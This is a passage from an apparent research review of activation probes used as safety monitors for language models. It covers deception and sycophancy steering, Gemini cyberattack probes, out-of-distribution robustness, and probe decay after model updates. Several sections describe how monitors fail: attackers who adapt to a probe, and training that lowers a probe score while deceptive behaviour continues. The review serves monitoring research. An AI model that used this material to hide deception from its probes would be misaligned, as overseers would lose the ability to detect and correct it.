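The best direction for reading a behaviour might be a poor one for producing it. Suppose deception changes a feature x from −1 to +1, but x also contains a lot of noise, and a second feature y contains only that noise. The best probe is x − y, which cancels the noise and classifies every text correctly. The difference of means is (2, 0), because deception doesn't change y. Adding (2, 0) to an honest text's features therefore has the same effect on them as deception. Adding (1, −1), the probe's direction, raises the probe's score by the same amount, but it moves x only half as far and also changes y, which deception leaves alone.

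The reversal for sycophancy may come from the choice of tokens. The best detector used only the last token of the reply, but Bajwa and Poesio never steered with that direction. They steered with a difference of means averaged over the whole reply, most of which follows a fixed template. That direction was one of the two worst sycophancy detectors.

The effect of steering also depends on the output measured. Bajwa and Poesio had the model write its own replies and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate them from 1 to 10. On unfamiliar data, steering towards deception changed the average rating by at most 1.4 points. For sycophancy, steering with the difference of means at strength 1 raised the rating from about 1 to 9.4, but had an effect of −0.92 on the model's judgement of existing transcripts. The replies also became much less coherent. Each average covers only 24 replies, but a direction that changes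 how a model judges deception need not make the model deceive.

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) found a larger gap between reading and steering in Pythia, a family of models with public snapshots from throughout training. Probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 after only 1,000 steps of model training. Yet adding the probe's direction had no more effect than adding a random one in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage. In four others, it pushed answers the wrong way. Early in training, the largest model's own answers were barely better than guesses, so it may not have been using the information. But a failure to steer is weak evidence that a model doesn't use the information, because the probe's direction may be the wrong one to add.

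### When prediction is enough

A monitor only has to raise an alarm in the right cases, so for a fixed model and inputs like those in the tests, it doesn't matter whether the model itself uses what the probe reads. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe work at Google DeepMind on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They judged the probes by their errors and didn't test whether Gemini uses the same features. The best probes performed about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash classifier at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the work informed probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

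The objection is even stronger for a new head on a separate guard model. The guard's features don't help produce the monitored model's behaviour, so the head can only be useful as a predictor.

A probe must still predict accurately on the inputs that a deployed monitor will receive. The DeepMind team found that existing probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. They addressed this by using the highest token score instead of an average and by training on more varied data. Neither change required knowing how the model uses the features. However, these methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the probe.

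### New settings

Features that the model uses may be more reliable when conditions change than features it doesn't use. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five tasks for which researchers already understood some of the model's internal steps. In one task, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had to say whether an item's price fell within a given range.

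They located the features responsible for a step by swapping them between prompts and checking that the answer changed as expected. They then trained probes to predict whether the model's answer was correct, and tested the probes after changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the currency or the wording. The table averages the probes' AUROCs over the five tasks and ten changes.

| Features given to the probe | Familiar prompts | Changed prompts |
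|---|---|---|
| Features with a known causal role | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Features outside the known steps | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The price task and a factual recall task give the clearest comparison. On familiar prompts, the probe on causal features and the probe on the last token both scored 0.955 on the price task and 0.895 on factual recall. On all four changed versions of these tasks, the probe on causal features scored 0.02 to 0.10 higher, a difference that testing only on familiar prompts would have missed.

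This advantage may not extend to every safety probe. Huang and colleagues predicted whether the model's own answer was right, so the features that produce the answer had to be relevant. Causal features may help less in detecting harmful requests, because whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on what the model does with it. They should help more with deception, but researchers don't yet have a comparable account of how a model comes to deceive. Causal features can also be poor predictors. Some features in early layers strongly affected the answer but poorly predicted whether it would be correct.

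### Retraining

Updating a model can make a probe perform worse even when the inputs stay the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and tested them after 12 kinds of update. Light fine-tuning lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in 43% to 54% of cases, while quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, did so in 1.9%.

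This seems to conflict with Tsatsos's finding that harm probes survive fine-tuning, but the training data probably explains much of the difference. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, and Duan's XSTest probes were also stable, with large drops in only 8% of cases across all updates. The rate was 36% for probes trained on another set of harm labels and 57% for probes that detect personal information.

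New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so most of the information was still present but no longer along the old direction. In a smaller test, Duan realigned the updated model's features with the original ones without using labels, and this repaired all 111 cases that needed it. A team can therefore maintain a predictive monitor by retesting and repairing it after each update.

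Fine-tuning might do more to preserve features the model uses than features it doesn't, but Duan's results don't settle this. The XSTest probes were the most stable, but they also started with the highest AUROC, at 0.99, compared with 0.85 for personal information. Their features may have had more room to shift before the probes made mistakes.

Causal evidence matters most if developers train a model to lower its probe score. If no later computation uses the probe's direction, training can lower the score to any value without changing what the model does, so the probe will stop flagging the behaviour even though it continues. If the behaviour depends on that direction, lowering the score should weaken the behaviour too, unless the model learns to produce it through other features.

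### Claims about what a model represents

Showing that a harm classifier "understands" deception, or that suppressing a direction would stop a model from lying, requires intervening on the model. For a guard model, a team could remove the deception direction by mean projection and compare the guard's harm verdicts on lies before and after. Removing random directions would show how much of any change comes from general damage. The team should also check that a new probe can no longer find deception in later layers. If the new probe finds none and the verdicts don't change, the guard probably carries linearly readable information about deception without using it to judge harm.
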